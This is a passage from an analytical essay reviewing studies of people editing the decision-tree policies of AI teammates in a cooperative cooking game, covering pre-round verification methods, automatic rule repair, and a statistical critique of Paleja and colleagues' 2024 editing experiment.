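A less obvious version comes from habits the user formed around the agent's old faults. A user who has learned to step aside whenever the agent comes around the ring will probably keep doing so after an edit has made the agent stay put. The score may fall in the first round after the edit and recover in the second without another edit. A user who edits again straight away may undo a good edit because of a problem that was about to disappear.

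A learning thermostat causes a slower form of the same confusion. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) reports interviews with 23 people who lived with a Nest, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks. The Nest learned from people's adjustments but couldn't detect the intent behind them, and people found it hard to understand how it worked. If somebody turns up the heat on one unusually cold evening, such a device may treat this as a lasting preference, and the person then has to undo the change. Some participants developed workarounds. The adjustments were data for a learning algorithm rather than edits to a rule, so the study is more relevant to agents that change themselves than to trees that only a person can change.

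### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

People like having control over an algorithm, even when that control is slight. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), people chose between using their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and the size of the change they were allowed to make had little effect on this preference. In one of the experiments, people who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process.

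If people are about as satisfied when allowed to make a tiny change as when allowed to make a large one, a designer can't judge from their satisfaction whether the changes were good. McDonald and Gonzalez found something similar in Overcooked, where people rated a partner higher when they could choose its settings, even if the score was the same.

Ahn and colleagues' students did worse work with the editable profiles but rated their overall experience higher, at 3.9 compared with 3.4, though the difference in ratings wasn't significant. Ahn and colleagues describe the scale as running from 1 for "extremely" to 5 for "not at all", yet they treat higher numbers as better, so the labels are probably reversed. They suspect that the students couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones. If so, immediate feedback wouldn't have helped, because the students would have had to recognize a mistake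 to learn from it.

Satisfaction has practical value. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants made better forecasts when they could modify the algorithm, because they used it more often instead of relying on their own judgment. A cook who has edited their partner's policy may likewise be less inclined to ignore the partner. This is a reason to offer an editor, but it would apply even if the editor's changes made no difference.

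### When the person knows more than the training did

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car parts retailer that used a program to decide which products to remove from its stores. The retailer followed the program in randomly chosen stores and let its merchants overrule it in the others. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, although the study also found situations where they helped.

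However, the merchants raised profits on products whose sales were still growing. Their gain per product and store was roughly three times their loss on mature or declining products, which presumably outnumbered the growing ones. A growing product has a short sales history, so a merchant may know things about demand that aren't yet in the data, whereas years of sales data for an older product already reflect most of what the merchant knows.

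*Editable XAI* found the same reversal in a 43-person experiment. The researchers gave participants guideline rules in advance, drawn from data that the AI hadn't learned from. On those data, the rules that people had edited by hand were 71.4% accurate, compared with 49.5% for the uneditable AI. This shows that people can put knowledge into a model by editing it, but not how often they have any to add, since the researchers supplied the knowledge here.

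Sometimes the score doesn't account for what the person knows. Many students in Ahn and colleagues' study were frustrated that the system kept recommending stories they had already read, and some of their edits may have been attempts to push those stories down the list. The researchers counted any relevant recommendation as correct, even if the student had seen the same news before, so a sensible edit could lower the score.

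Leaving an algorithm alone has risks too. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes pricing programs that followed competitors' prices until a textbook cost $23 million, and others that offered thousands of products for a penny. Anybody looking at these prices could have seen the mistake. But people who are allowed to step in don't always use what they know. In *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices, which in theory let them use their knowledge of the area. The managers left prices alone for two months, then tended to raise those of expensive drugs.

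Users of a cooking agent are most likely to have better information than its training provided about their own plans and preferences, such as wanting to make tomato soup. Training is a better source for how often the pot fills up while both cooks are away, or how many dishes a round usually takes. A user who wants to change a rule because the agent "gets too many dishes" is relying on memory of a few rounds, while the agent has practiced for thousands. The user may still be right if the agent's training partner used fewer dishes than they do.

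## Checking an edit before the next round

Paleja and colleagues suggested using simulation, consistency checks and formal verification to check an edited policy before the next round, but they tested none of these. The evidence therefore comes from other systems, such as soccer robots and simulated grids. A builder would start with the checks that need only the tree, because they take a fraction of a second, and leave the ones that need a model of the partner for later.

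### Checks that need only the tree

The quickest check is for rules that can never apply. Contextual pruning already finds tests that repeat or contradict an earlier test of the same feature. To find contradictions between features, the program also needs a few facts about the kitchen, such as "a cook can hold only one thing". It can then go through every combination of feature values, discard those that contradict a fact, and list the leaves that none of the remaining combinations reach. A user who tests whether an agent already holding an onion is also holding a dish would learn of the mistake before playing. The same pass can flag leaves where an agent with empty hands is supposed to put down an ingredient.

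Two rules that undo each other are harder to find, because each makes sense in its own situation. To detect them, the builder has to describe how every macro-action changes the features. For example, "place it on the counter" changes "agent holds an onion" from yes to no and "onion on the counter" from no to yes. The program can then follow the tree from one situation to the next, assuming the partner stands still, and warn the user if the agent returns to an earlier situation without having delivered anything. This would catch the agent that keeps picking up and putting down the same onion, but it would also falsely flag an agent that is right to wait for its partner.

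The program can also compare the old and new trees' odds in every situation, since there are only 8,192 combinations of feature values. A leaf at depth four, reached by testing four different features, leaves the other nine free, so it covers 2⁹ = 512 combinations, or 6.25% of the total.

This comparison would have exposed the bad edit in the fourth-onion example. The user changed "put it in the pot" to "place ingredient on counter". Only one test leads to that leaf, so the edit changes the agent's action in 4,096 combinations, half of the total. The better edit sends the agent for a dish if the partner already has an onion. It applies only after three tests, so it changes the action in 1,024 combinations.

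The program can pair each leaf of the old tree with each leaf of the new one, which gives at most 16 × 16 = 256 pairs, and describe only the pairs whose actions differ. This would be easier to read than a list of a thousand combinations. For the better edit, the description would be one sentence: "When you have an onion, the agent doesn't, and the pot isn't full, the agent now gets a dish instead of an onion." If no pair differs, the edit does nothing, and the user should know that too.

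The share of feature combinations that an edit changes can be very different from the share of play it changes, because many combinations never occur. Suppose eight of the 13 features record whether each cook is holding an onion, a tomato, a dish or a soup. Those eight features have 256 combinations, but each cook can be in only five states, counting empty hands, so only 25 are possible. Even if the other five features can vary freely, only 25 × 32 = 800 of the 8,192 combinations can occur, or about 10%.

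The combinations that do occur are not equally common. A leaf for situations where neither cook has an onion, there is none on the counter and the pot isn't full covers 6.25% of the combinations, yet every round begins there. The program can use a log of past rounds to estimate a leaf's share of play, but the log is short. If a macro-action takes about 10 timesteps, a 200-timestep round contains about 20 decisions, and so at most about 20 different combinations. The log also comes from the old policy, and some situations that were rare under that policy may become common after the edit.

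### Proving that something never happens

Checking every combination of feature values is enough to prove a rule about single decisions. If the agent must never lift a hot pot while its partner's hands are near, the program only has to confirm that "lift the pot" has probability 0 wherever the feature for nearby hands is 1. A requirement such as "every finished soup gets served" instead concerns a sequence of decisions by both cooks. Model checking, a form of formal verification, can handle such requirements by exploring every state the system can reach and either proving that the requirement holds or finding a way to break it.

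Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues, in *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions* (2018), applied model checking to programs that people write for social robots. In their tool, RoVer, a designer connects ready-made blocks such as greeting somebody, asking a question and handing over a package. The researchers wrote the social norms in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The rule against interrupting people is

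G ( humanSpeaking → ¬robotSpeaking ),

where G means "in every state". Another operator, F, means "at some point in the future", so "F Farewell" requires the robot to say goodbye eventually. If a design breaks a norm, RoVer describes the problem in plain English and, for some norms, shows which block is responsible.

Nine students each designed a robot to answer questions at the entrance to a university building. Five then looked for errors using RoVer's feedback, and the other four used a printed list of the norms. The students with feedback judged the number of errors in their designs more accurately and found errors easier to locate and understand. They didn't find the errors significantly easier to fix, and their final designs weren't significantly better. But the tool turned off its feedback while students fixed errors, so nobody could check whether a repair had worked. An editor for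 a cooking agent should run the check again after every change.

The feedback also seems to have made the work harder. Students who received it rated their effort at an average of 3.70, compared with 2.75 for the others. Porfirio and colleagues tested only whether feedback reduced effort. A two-sided test on their published figures gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the increase, but nine people are too few for the result to be conclusive.

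The main difficulty in checking a cooking agent is that a model checker covers everything the human partner might do, including nothing. On Forced Coordination, no tree can guarantee that a soup gets served, because the partner can prevent it by standing still. RoVer's check for the farewell has the same problem, so it assumes that the human won't keep the robot waiting forever. A builder would need similar assumptions, and the proof would hold only for partners who satisfy them.

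RoVer also doesn't account for how likely events are, so it reports a violation even if the cause is very improbable. This would be a nuisance with leaves that hold odds. The edited supplying agent still has a 0.1% chance of fetching three onions in a row, so an analysis like RoVer's would report that it violates "a dish within three choices". *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) describes a method for policies that choose actions at random. It can check a requirement such as "a dish within three choices, with probability at least 99%", which this agent meets. The method needs a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. To build one for a kitchen, somebody would have to estimate how likely each of the partner's actions is.

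Most users can't write temporal logic. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets people state requirements in ordinary language for a plan that a language model then writes. The system translates each requirement into logic and back into English, and the user confirms that the meaning is unchanged before the model checker uses it. In a study with 12 people, this kind of checking improved users' ratings of plan quality and of their own control. The plans were for everyday tasks and came from GPT-4, so the study is evidence that ordinary users can take part in verification, but not that they can verify a learned policy.

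Stating the requirement may be harder than checking it. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) reports that researchers have seldom formally specified "correct" behavior towards a person. "Don't get in my way" would be a natural request in a narrow kitchen, but a model checker needs a definition of how close is too close and for how long.

### Repairing a rule automatically

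A program that finds a violation could also try to fix it. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for decision trees controlling simple physical systems, such as a cart balancing a pole. The program represents all permitted starting positions as boxes. The tree's tests split each box into pieces that share one action, and the program calculates where each piece could be one step later. It repeats this until a piece leaves the safe region or it reaches the limit of 200 steps. If the pole could fall, the program traces the failure back 10 steps and retrains the tree, starting half of the practice rounds from the dangerous positions.

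This raised the average number of steps that König and colleagues could prove safe for the balancing task from 63.8 to at least 92.7. On another task, driving a car out of a valley, the method turned an unsafe policy into one that provably reached the goal in 53 of 60 runs. None of their balancing policies with near-maximal reward was provably safe for all 200 steps, and one was provably safe for only 27. The boxes are slightly too large, so some of these policies may be safer than the proof shows, but a high average score still can't replace a safety check.

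The method requires an exact model of how the cart moves, and no such model exists for a human cook. Retraining can also change any part of the tree, including the rule the user just wrote.

In *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT*, Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2018) change only the numbers in a person's program. Their robots switch between behaviors, such as going to the ball and kicking it, when certain conditions hold. After a failure, a roboticist looks through the log and marks a few moments when the robot should have switched, without saying which number is wrong.

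In their example, the robot should have kicked at timestep 5 but kept going to the ball. With the values from the log filled in, it kicks only if

- π/60 < *aimMargin*, which is π/50;
- 50 < *maxDist*, which is 80;
- 40 < 0.5 × *maxDist*;
- 5 > 2 + *kickTimeout*, which is 2.

Only the third condition fails, since half of 80 is exactly 40. The program raises *maxDist* to 80.5 and leaves the other numbers alone. In general, it looks for the changes δ that minimize

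Σᵢ wᵢ + Σⱼ |δⱼ|,

where wᵢ is 0 if the new numbers satisfy correction i and a fixed penalty H if they don't. The second sum keeps the changes small. The penalty lets the program drop a correction that contradicts the others or would require too large a change. As printed, the formula adds changes in angles to changes in distances, so the choice of units affects which number the program adjusts.

Holtz and colleagues compared this method with an expert who had 30 minutes to adjust the numbers by hand. The table gives success rates on thousands of simulated tests.

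| Robot's task | Original | Expert | Automatic repair | Corrections used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in robot soccer | 42% | 44% | 89% | 2 |
| Deflect a pass | 1% | 65% | 80% | 3 |
| Dock with a charger | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 |

On a real soccer robot, three corrections raised the success rate from about 25% to 73%, and two more raised it to about 85%. The result depends on which moments the person marks. With randomly chosen corrections for the attacker, the average success rate peaked at 87% after 23 corrections.

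The method assumes that the conditions are right and only the numbers are wrong. An extended version, *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (2020), also lets people mark a switch that should not have happened, but it still repairs the same kind of state machine. In the cooking tree, the only numbers to repair are the odds in the leaves. If the user marked the moment when the agent went for the fourth onion, the method could make "get a dish" more likely in that leaf, but the agent would then also bring more dishes to an empty pot. The rule needs a new test for what the partner is holding. A builder could extend the method to search for the smallest change to the tree that corrects the marked moments without changing the agent's other logged decisions. That search should be manageable because there are so few features and macro-actions.

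### Simulating the edited agent

None of these checks predicts the score. For that, the program can play the old and new versions many times with a simulated partner. How many rounds it needs depends on how much scores vary. Over 50 simulated rounds on Optional Collaboration, the unedited tree's score had a standard deviation σ of 18.89. To detect a gain of Δ points with 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the gain is real, at the 5% significance level, each version needs about

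n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

rounds. For a gain of 20 points, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.892 ≈ 14 rounds per version. (A correction for small samples makes it 15.) A gain of 10 points would take four times as many.

A simulator can play 28 rounds while the user waits, but a person would need about four hours at the pace of the 2024 experiment, where eight-round sessions averaged 71 minutes, including questionnaires and any editing. The user's own play would also improve during that time. Playing two rounds with each version would be too few to tell whether an edit produced a 20-point gain, because the chance of detecting a real gain of that size is only about 18%, even if the user's scores vary no more than the simulated ones.

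The simulated rounds test the edit only with the simulated partner. Suppose the unedited agent never brought dishes, so the user learned to fetch them. A partner model fitted to those rounds fetches dishes too. If the user then edits the agent to bring dishes, both simulated cooks arrive with a dish while the pot lacks onions. The simulated score drops, and the program advises against an edit that would work well as soon as the user stopped fetching dishes. The program can also favor an edit that works badly, if the simulated partner makes way for the agent and the user doesn't.

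Running more rounds doesn't correct a wrong assumption that they all share. A builder could instead test the edit with several partners, such as one that keeps the user's old habits, one that has adapted to the new agent, and one that plays clumsily. If the edit helps with all three, the result is fairly trustworthy. If it helps only with the partner that has adapted, the program can tell the user what they would have to do differently.

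### How well people judge an update

The program could show the user both versions in action, instead of a score, and let them decide. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested how well people make this decision and which demonstrations help. Their agent moved around a grid and gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step.

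In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play on one board and marked the actions they would have chosen differently. The system then selected, from a small set of pretrained policies, the one that agreed most often with all the corrections so far. Some updates made the agent worse, and the researchers told participants that this could happen. Participants then compared the old and new policies side by side and accepted or rejected the update.

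The analysis included 280 participants in four groups. One group saw both policies on the board where they had given their corrections. Another saw them on a board drawn at random from a set of 18, and a third saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most, which the researchers call a salient-contrast demonstration. The control group saw no demonstration and could not choose between the policies, because the system adopted every update.

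The researchers counted a decision as correct if the participant kept the policy with the higher average score over all 18 boards. By this measure, people who saw the largest difference did significantly better than every other group, mainly because they were better at judging harmful updates. They judged 72.7% of these correctly, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board again. The same-board group therefore accepted most of the updates that made the agent worse, even though they had a direct comparison.

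The control group's results help explain this. Updates improved the agent's score on the correction board 74% of the time, but improved its average over all boards only 65% of the time. The system chose each update to fit corrections from that board, so testing it there tended to make it look better than it was overall. People who saw that board again recognized an improvement in its score 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the largest difference. The first group then wrongly assumed that the improvement applied to other boards.

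People who saw the largest difference made better decisions than those who saw the same board, but they gave the explanations a lower average rating for helping them see how their feedback changed the agent (4.55, compared with 5.06). The higher rating for the same board makes sense, because it shows the agent doing what the person had just asked for. Average scores on the whole satisfaction questionnaire did not differ significantly (4.98 for the same board and 4.90 for the largest difference), so satisfaction scores didn't indicate which demonstrations were more useful.

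After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or their agent would play a game for a bonus. The group that had seen the largest differences had trained better agents than the random-board and control groups. It was also the only group in which people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who played themselves. This group chose the agent more often than the other groups did, but the difference was significant only compared with the random-board group.

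Some of the p-values are probably too small. The test statistics are too large for an analysis with one value per person, so the researchers seem to have counted each participant's five choices as if they came from different people. The gap between 72.7% and 42.0% is large enough that this may not matter much.

A more serious limitation is that the system used the true scoring rule to pick the board with the largest difference. A system that has this rule can calculate which policy is better without a person's judgment. That judgment is most useful when the score leaves something out, such as the person's wish to make tomato soup. In that case, a builder could pick the demonstration by how much the two policies' actions differ.

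For an edited cooking tree, comparing all combinations already identifies situations where the agent now acts differently. The program could show the one likely to come up most often, together with a replay of the incident that prompted the edit. Solomon and colleagues also recommend combining the two kinds of demonstration. A replay alone would show the user that the agent no longer stands at the pot with a fourth onion, but not that the first three onions are now on the counter.

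### Keeping, reverting and protecting

Some bad edits will pass every check, so users need a way to restore an earlier version. A version history stores each tree with its score and the user's reason for the change. The history takes up almost no storage, but the user has to write down the reasons, and a score from a single round may make a good version look bad. Restoring a version also changes only the agent, so a user who has spent three rounds adapting to the new version may play badly with the old one at first.

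Stored incidents can also serve as tests. When the user fixes the fourth onion, the program can save that situation with the action the agent should take, and warn the user if a later edit changes that action. This prevents old problems from coming back unnoticed when the user deletes a patch to make room. The tests can become outdated, though, because the right action may change when the user starts to play differently.

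An accept-or-revert rule goes further by keeping the new policy only if it passes a comparison with the old one. In one group of Paleja and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the agent changed its own policy. The system simulated the updated agent with a model of the user and restored the old policy if the update was not an improvement. König and colleagues' program keeps a retrained balancing tree only if it can prove the new tree safe for at least as many steps as the old one. Zhang and colleagues' program also accepts only some of the language model's revisions.

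The rule's reliability depends on how many rounds are simulated with each version. With one round each, the rule does no better than a user who judges by the next round, and it keeps more than a third of edits that lower the average score by 10 points. With 14 rounds each, the standard error of the difference in average score is 18.89 × √(2/14) ≈ 7.1, and the rule keeps such an edit about 8% of the time.

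Even a reliable comparison will reject some good edits. A user may knowingly accept a lower score to make the agent help with tomato soup. Other edits work only in pairs. If the agent starts leaving onions on the counter before the user has added a rule for bringing dishes, the score may fall until that rule is added. Porfirio and colleagues noticed something similar in RoVer, where removing one error often introduced others temporarily. It therefore seems better to test a person's edits as a batch, and to recommend reversals rather than make them automatically.

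Protected rules are for cases where even one bad round is unacceptable, such as the kitchen robot's check for clear hands. The builder could put this test at the top of the tree and lock it. In the 2024 editor, which allows four tests per path, that would leave the user three tests per path and at most eight leaves on each side of the locked test. The builder could instead add a separate filter that blocks "lift the pot" whenever hands are near. The user would then keep all 16 leaves, but the editor would have to display the filter too, or the tree on the screen would no longer show the agent's whole policy.

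If the robot checks for hands only when it starts a macro-action, neither version protects someone who reaches in halfway through. The filter has to keep checking while the robot moves.

Somebody also has to decide which rules to lock. *VeriPlan* gives every rule a slider for how strictly the plan must follow it, which suits preferences such as who fetches the dishes. A slider on the rule about hands would let the user turn that rule off after a slow round. Locking that rule prevents this, but a locked rule can be wrong, for example if a faulty sensor reports hands that aren't there and the robot never lifts the pot. The user can't fix that in the editor, and may start lifting the hot pot themselves. A builder who locks a rule should show users the reason for it and give them a way to report when it is applied wrongly.

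## Measuring whether editing improves the team

A check before the next round can confirm that an edit does what the user intended, but only an experiment with people can show whether teams get better because one member can edit the other's policy. Paleja and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2024 with 50 participants, ten of whom could edit their partner's policy.

### Five groups of ten

The participants were 18 to 32 years old and came from a university. The researchers assigned them at random to five groups, which differed in the partner they had and in what happened between rounds:

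- In the editing group, participants changed the agent's tree and looked at the result before playing again.
- In the AI-led group, the agent changed its own tree. The system adjusted a model of the participant to copy their recent play, then gave the tree five minutes of reinforcement learning with that model as its partner. If the new tree did worse than the old one in simulated rounds with the model, the system kept the old one. Participants then saw the tree.
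- In the visible-tree group, participants looked at the tree, which never changed.
- In the hidden-tree group, participants played with the same unchanging tree but saw only a page that gave them a pause.
- In the Fictitious Co-Play group, participants played with an unchanging neural network and saw the same kind of page.

On each map, the first four groups started with the same tree. This is the experiment's main strength, because each comparison isolates one factor. The hidden-tree and visible-tree groups differ only in whether people can see the rules, and the visible-tree and editing groups differ in whether people can change them.

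Each participant answered questions about their personality and their experience with video games and decision trees, then practiced with an agent that acted at random. They played four rounds on each of two maps, Forced Coordination and Optional Collaboration, with the order of the maps chosen at random. The researchers told them to aim for the highest score in the fourth round. Participants rated their workload after each round and their partner after each map. Sessions averaged 71 minutes (standard deviation 20), and participants earned $20 an hour.

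The AI-led condition was probably weaker than its name suggests. Paleja and colleagues limited the training to five minutes to keep sessions short, and warn that so little simulated play may not improve the policy. Whenever an update failed the comparison, the participant got the old tree again, just as people in the visible-tree group did. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

### Scores on the two maps

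The main analysis compares the groups on each participant's best score out of the four rounds on a map. It uses a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all 50 scores and checks whether the groups' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. The groups differed significantly on both maps (χ²(4) = 20.15 on Forced Coordination and 29.92 on Optional Collaboration, both p < 0.001). Differences between groups account for 41% of the variation in ranks on the first map and 61% on the second (each statistic divided by 49, one less than the number of participants).

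An appendix repeats the analysis for the fourth round alone. The table gives the pairwise results of both analyses, with a dash where the paper reports no significant difference.

| Comparison | Forced Coordination, best of four | Forced Coordination, round four | Optional Collaboration, best of four | Optional Collaboration, round four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play and editing | Co-Play higher (p < 0.001) | Co-Play higher (p < 0.01) | – | – |
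| Fictitious Co-Play and AI-led | Co-Play higher (p < 0.01) | – (p = 0.0275, limit 0.025) | Co-Play higher (p < 0.001) | Co-Play higher (p < 0.01) |
| Fictitious Co-Play and visible tree | Co-Play higher (p < 0.01) | Co-Play higher (p < 0.01) | Co-Play higher (p < 0.001) | Co-Play higher (p < 0.01) |
| Fictitious Co-Play and hidden tree | Co-Play higher (p < 0.05) | Co-Play higher (p < 0.01) | Co-Play higher (p < 0.001) | Co-Play higher (p < 0.01) |
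| Editing and AI-led | – | – | Editing higher (p < 0.05) | – |
| Editing and visible tree | – | – | Editing higher (p < 0.05) | Editing higher (no p-value given) |
| Editing and hidden tree | – | – | Editing higher (p < 0.05) | – |
| Visible and hidden tree | – | – | – | – |

On Forced Coordination, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play network had the best scores. Editing gave no measurable advantage over leaving the tree alone and may even have hurt. All the groups are the same size, so a smaller p-value in these comparisons means a larger gap in average rank. The p-value is smallest between Fictitious Co-Play and editing, so the editors' best scores ranked lowest of the five groups, though not significantly lower than those of the other tree groups. Several editors still beat the Fictitious Co-Play group's highest score in rounds three and four, so editing on this map apparently produced a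 few excellent teams and many poor ones.

Editing looks useful in Optional Collaboration, where it helped people improve a weak partner. The editors' best scores were significantly higher than those of every other group that played with a tree, and not significantly lower than the network's. But editing didn't get people to pass ingredients, the strategy that the map was designed to reward. Two scripted cooks earn 408 points there that way, and no group came near that score.

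Seeing the tree without being able to change it made no measurable difference on either map. With ten people per group, this is weak evidence that seeing it has no effect. For 80% power at the 5% level, a comparison of two such groups needs the true difference to be at least

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/10) ≈ 1.25

standard deviations, even before any correction for making several comparisons. An effect half that size would be well worth having and would usually go undetected. The same applies to the editing and Fictitious Co-Play groups on Optional Collaboration. Their scores weren't significantly different, but that doesn't make them equal.

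Information about a partner can also change how people play without raising the score. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, had 60 people work with an agent on a fast-paced surveillance task. Some first read documentation about the agent, some practiced with it, and some got no preparation. Those who read the documentation adopted sophisticated team strategies fastest, but they also played more cautiously, which kept them from high scores. Researchers who recorded only scores would miss the faster adoption of strategies, and might blame the documentation for the lack of high scores without seeing that caution was the cause.

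### Why the best of four rounds is a poor measure

Taking the best of several scores rewards teams whose scores vary. If a participant's four scores are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is

E[ max(X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄) ] ≈ μ + 1.03σ.

Suppose two participants both average 200 points. One plays with a fixed tree, and their scores have a standard deviation of 20, so their best score averages about 221. The other edits the tree after every round, which raises the standard deviation to 60, so their best score averages about 262. Judged by best score, the second participant appears 41 points better, which is more than a single-ingredient soup is worth, although their average is the same.

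These numbers are invented, but editing very likely makes scores vary more, since the agent changes between rounds. The AI-led tree can change too, but the system discards updates that make it worse in simulation, so its scores should vary less than the editors'. The best-of-four measure therefore favors the editing group over every group it beat.

Being able to keep the tree that produced the best round would justify the measure only if the tree, and not luck, caused the high score. The editor in the experiment also had no stated way to save a tree, so a participant who wanted an old one back might have had to rebuild it.

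The fourth-round analysis avoids the problem because it uses one score per person, from a round chosen in advance. The fourth round is also the one participants were trying to do well in. On Forced Coordination, the conclusions about editing do not change. On Optional Collaboration, of the three advantages over other tree groups, only the one over the visible-tree group remains.

That remaining result is less solid than it looks. The visible-tree and hidden-tree groups played with an identical agent, and seeing the tree made no measurable difference. If it makes none, editing beat only one of two samples of the same condition. Comparing the editing group with all 20 people together would be more informative. The fourth-round analysis also uses a different method for this map, an analysis of variance followed by Tukey's test, which adjusts for the number of comparisons. Some of the advantages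 may therefore have disappeared because the test is stricter, not because the measure changed.

Unlike the best-of-four comparison, the fourth-round comparison adjusts for participants' characteristics. Its analysis of variance (F(4, 38) = 18.93, p < 0.001) has degrees of freedom that leave room for seven of them. Familiarity with decision trees had a strong effect (F(1, 38) = 16.12), which Paleja and colleagues report only as p < 0.05, although the statistic corresponds to about 0.0003. The adjustment matters because, with ten people per group, the editing group could easily have included more people who knew trees than the other groups did, by chance.

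I think the fourth-round result is the experiment's main evidence for editing. It suggests that on one of two maps, people who could edit a weak tree ended up with better teams than people who could only look at it.

### Improvement over the four rounds

Paleja and colleagues also compared each group's scores in the first and fourth rounds. No group improved significantly on Forced Coordination, but the editing and AI-led groups did on Optional Collaboration (both p < 0.01). A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the sizes of the changes, normally gives a p-value this low for ten people only if at least eight of them improved, so the gains in these two groups were widespread.

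The researchers infer that teams develop when the agent's policy is readable and can change, but they tested each group separately. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another don't show that the first gain was larger, and with such small groups the two gains could be almost the same. To support the inference, they would have to test the difference between the gains.

Another of their statistics suggests that the groups with a fixed agent improved on Optional Collaboration too. A Friedman test comparing each person's change in score on the two maps gave χ²(1) = 20.48. For two maps, this statistic is (a − b)² / n, where a and b are the numbers of people who improved more on each map. With 50 people and no ties, only a split of 41 to 9 gives 20.48. The 41 presumably improved more on Optional Collaboration, the only map where any group improved significantly. At most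 20 of them were in the editing and AI-led groups, so at least 21 were among the 30 people whose agent never changed. Something about the map, such as having more to learn, probably accounts for part of the improvement in every group.

The AI-led group improved significantly over the rounds, but its scores weren't significantly higher than those of the groups with a fixed tree. It may have started lower by chance, in which case some of the improvement was a return to normal. Or it may have improved only a little more than the fixed-tree groups did.

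### The dip on Forced Coordination

On Forced Coordination, the editors' average score fell after the first round and rose again towards the end. Paleja and colleagues interpret this through Bruce Tuckman's 1965 model of how small groups develop. In the model, members get to know each other and the task (forming), come into conflict over how to work (storming), agree on roles and habits (norming), and then use these to do the job well (performing). Performance often drops in the early stages and recovers later. On this reading, the editors and their agents went through forming and storming, and had started norming by the fourth round.

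The pattern may be due to chance, because the group's change over the rounds wasn't significant. If it is real, it has at least two simpler explanations. The tree for this map had only two leaves, so a mistake in editing either one would affect a large part of the agent's behavior. The first edit may also have broken something that worked, and later edits may have repaired it, which would produce the same curve even if the person and the agent had no relationship to develop.

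The other explanation for a dip in the second and third rounds is deliberate experimentation. Under the instructions, only the fourth round counted, so a sensible participant would use those rounds to try out risky edits.

Tuckman's model is also hard to disprove with data like these. Paleja and colleagues use it to explain both the dip on one map and the steady improvement on the other, which they link to norming. A flat line could mean that a team was stuck in an early stage or had reached the last one. The model would be more useful here with a separate measure of each stage, such as whether the two cooks had settled into stable roles.

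Researchers could separate the explanations by running every edited tree with the same simulated partner. A dip in the scores would point to bad edits. If the scores rose steadily while the teams got worse, the problem would be how people adjusted to the trees. Anyone who has the saved trees from 2024 could do this without recruiting new participants.

### Who benefited, and what they thought of it

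Participants who were more familiar with decision trees improved significantly more on Optional Collaboration (F = 7.45, p < 0.01). But the analysis pooled all five groups, so it doesn't show whether familiarity mattered more in the editing group, as it would if knowing trees made people better editors. On Forced Coordination, more conscientious participants tended to improve more, but the result wasn't significant. The researchers found no effect of video game experience, perhaps because participants rated their familiarity with games quite high, averaging 73 out of 100.

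People's ratings of their partner followed a similar pattern to the scores. On Forced Coordination, the ratings didn't differ significantly between groups. On Optional Collaboration, editors found the teamwork more fluent than people in the AI-led and hidden-tree groups did (both p < 0.01), and they viewed the agent more positively (both p < 0.05). The Fictitious Co-Play group trusted its agent more than those two groups did and thought it contributed more. Editors and the Fictitious Co-Play group didn't differ significantly on any rating.

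Paleja and colleagues conclude that being able to interact with the tree has significant subjective benefits. Showing this would require a significant difference between people who could edit the tree and people who could only see it, and they don't list one. Editors were happier than people who could neither see nor change the tree, but either ability could be responsible. The researchers also observe that people generally gave better ratings to agents that scored better, and the editors had already scored better when they filled in the questionnaire.

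The editor's average usability score was 58.25, with a standard deviation of 27.61. Some participants rated it above 75 and others below 35. If the figure comes from the ten people who edited, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 38 to 78, which is too wide to call the interface good or bad. The spread is more informative than the average, because an editor that some people find easy and others find nearly unusable could explain why Forced Coordination had a few excellent teams and many poor ones. The paper doesn't report whether the people who liked the editor were the ones who scored well.

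### What the comparison with the network can and can't show

In simulation, the Fictitious Co-Play agent was already much stronger than the tree before anyone played with it. Paleja and colleagues call this a confound, because people in the network's group may have scored higher because their partner was better at cooking, not because its rules were hidden. Comparing the visible tree with the hidden tree is a fair test of hiding the rules, since the two are exactly as strong as each other. Hiding the tree's rules made no measurable difference.

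On Optional Collaboration, the editors started with the weaker partner but did not end up significantly behind. This is the most encouraging result for editing, but a more sensitive experiment could easily overturn it.

The trained trees were so small that a participant who built a ten-leaf tree would have written most of the policy personally. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about programming a teammate than about modifying a learned one. A group that started from an empty tree would have shown how much the training helped. If its members did as well as the people who edited a trained tree, designers could skip the 12 hours of training.

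Some of the benefit of editing may come from the thinking it prompts, and that part would remain even if the edits themselves did nothing. Editors had unlimited time with the rules of the game in front of them and a reason to think hard about what had gone wrong in the last round. People in the visible-tree group could also study the tree, but they had less reason to because they couldn't change it.

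### Does practice alone raise the score?

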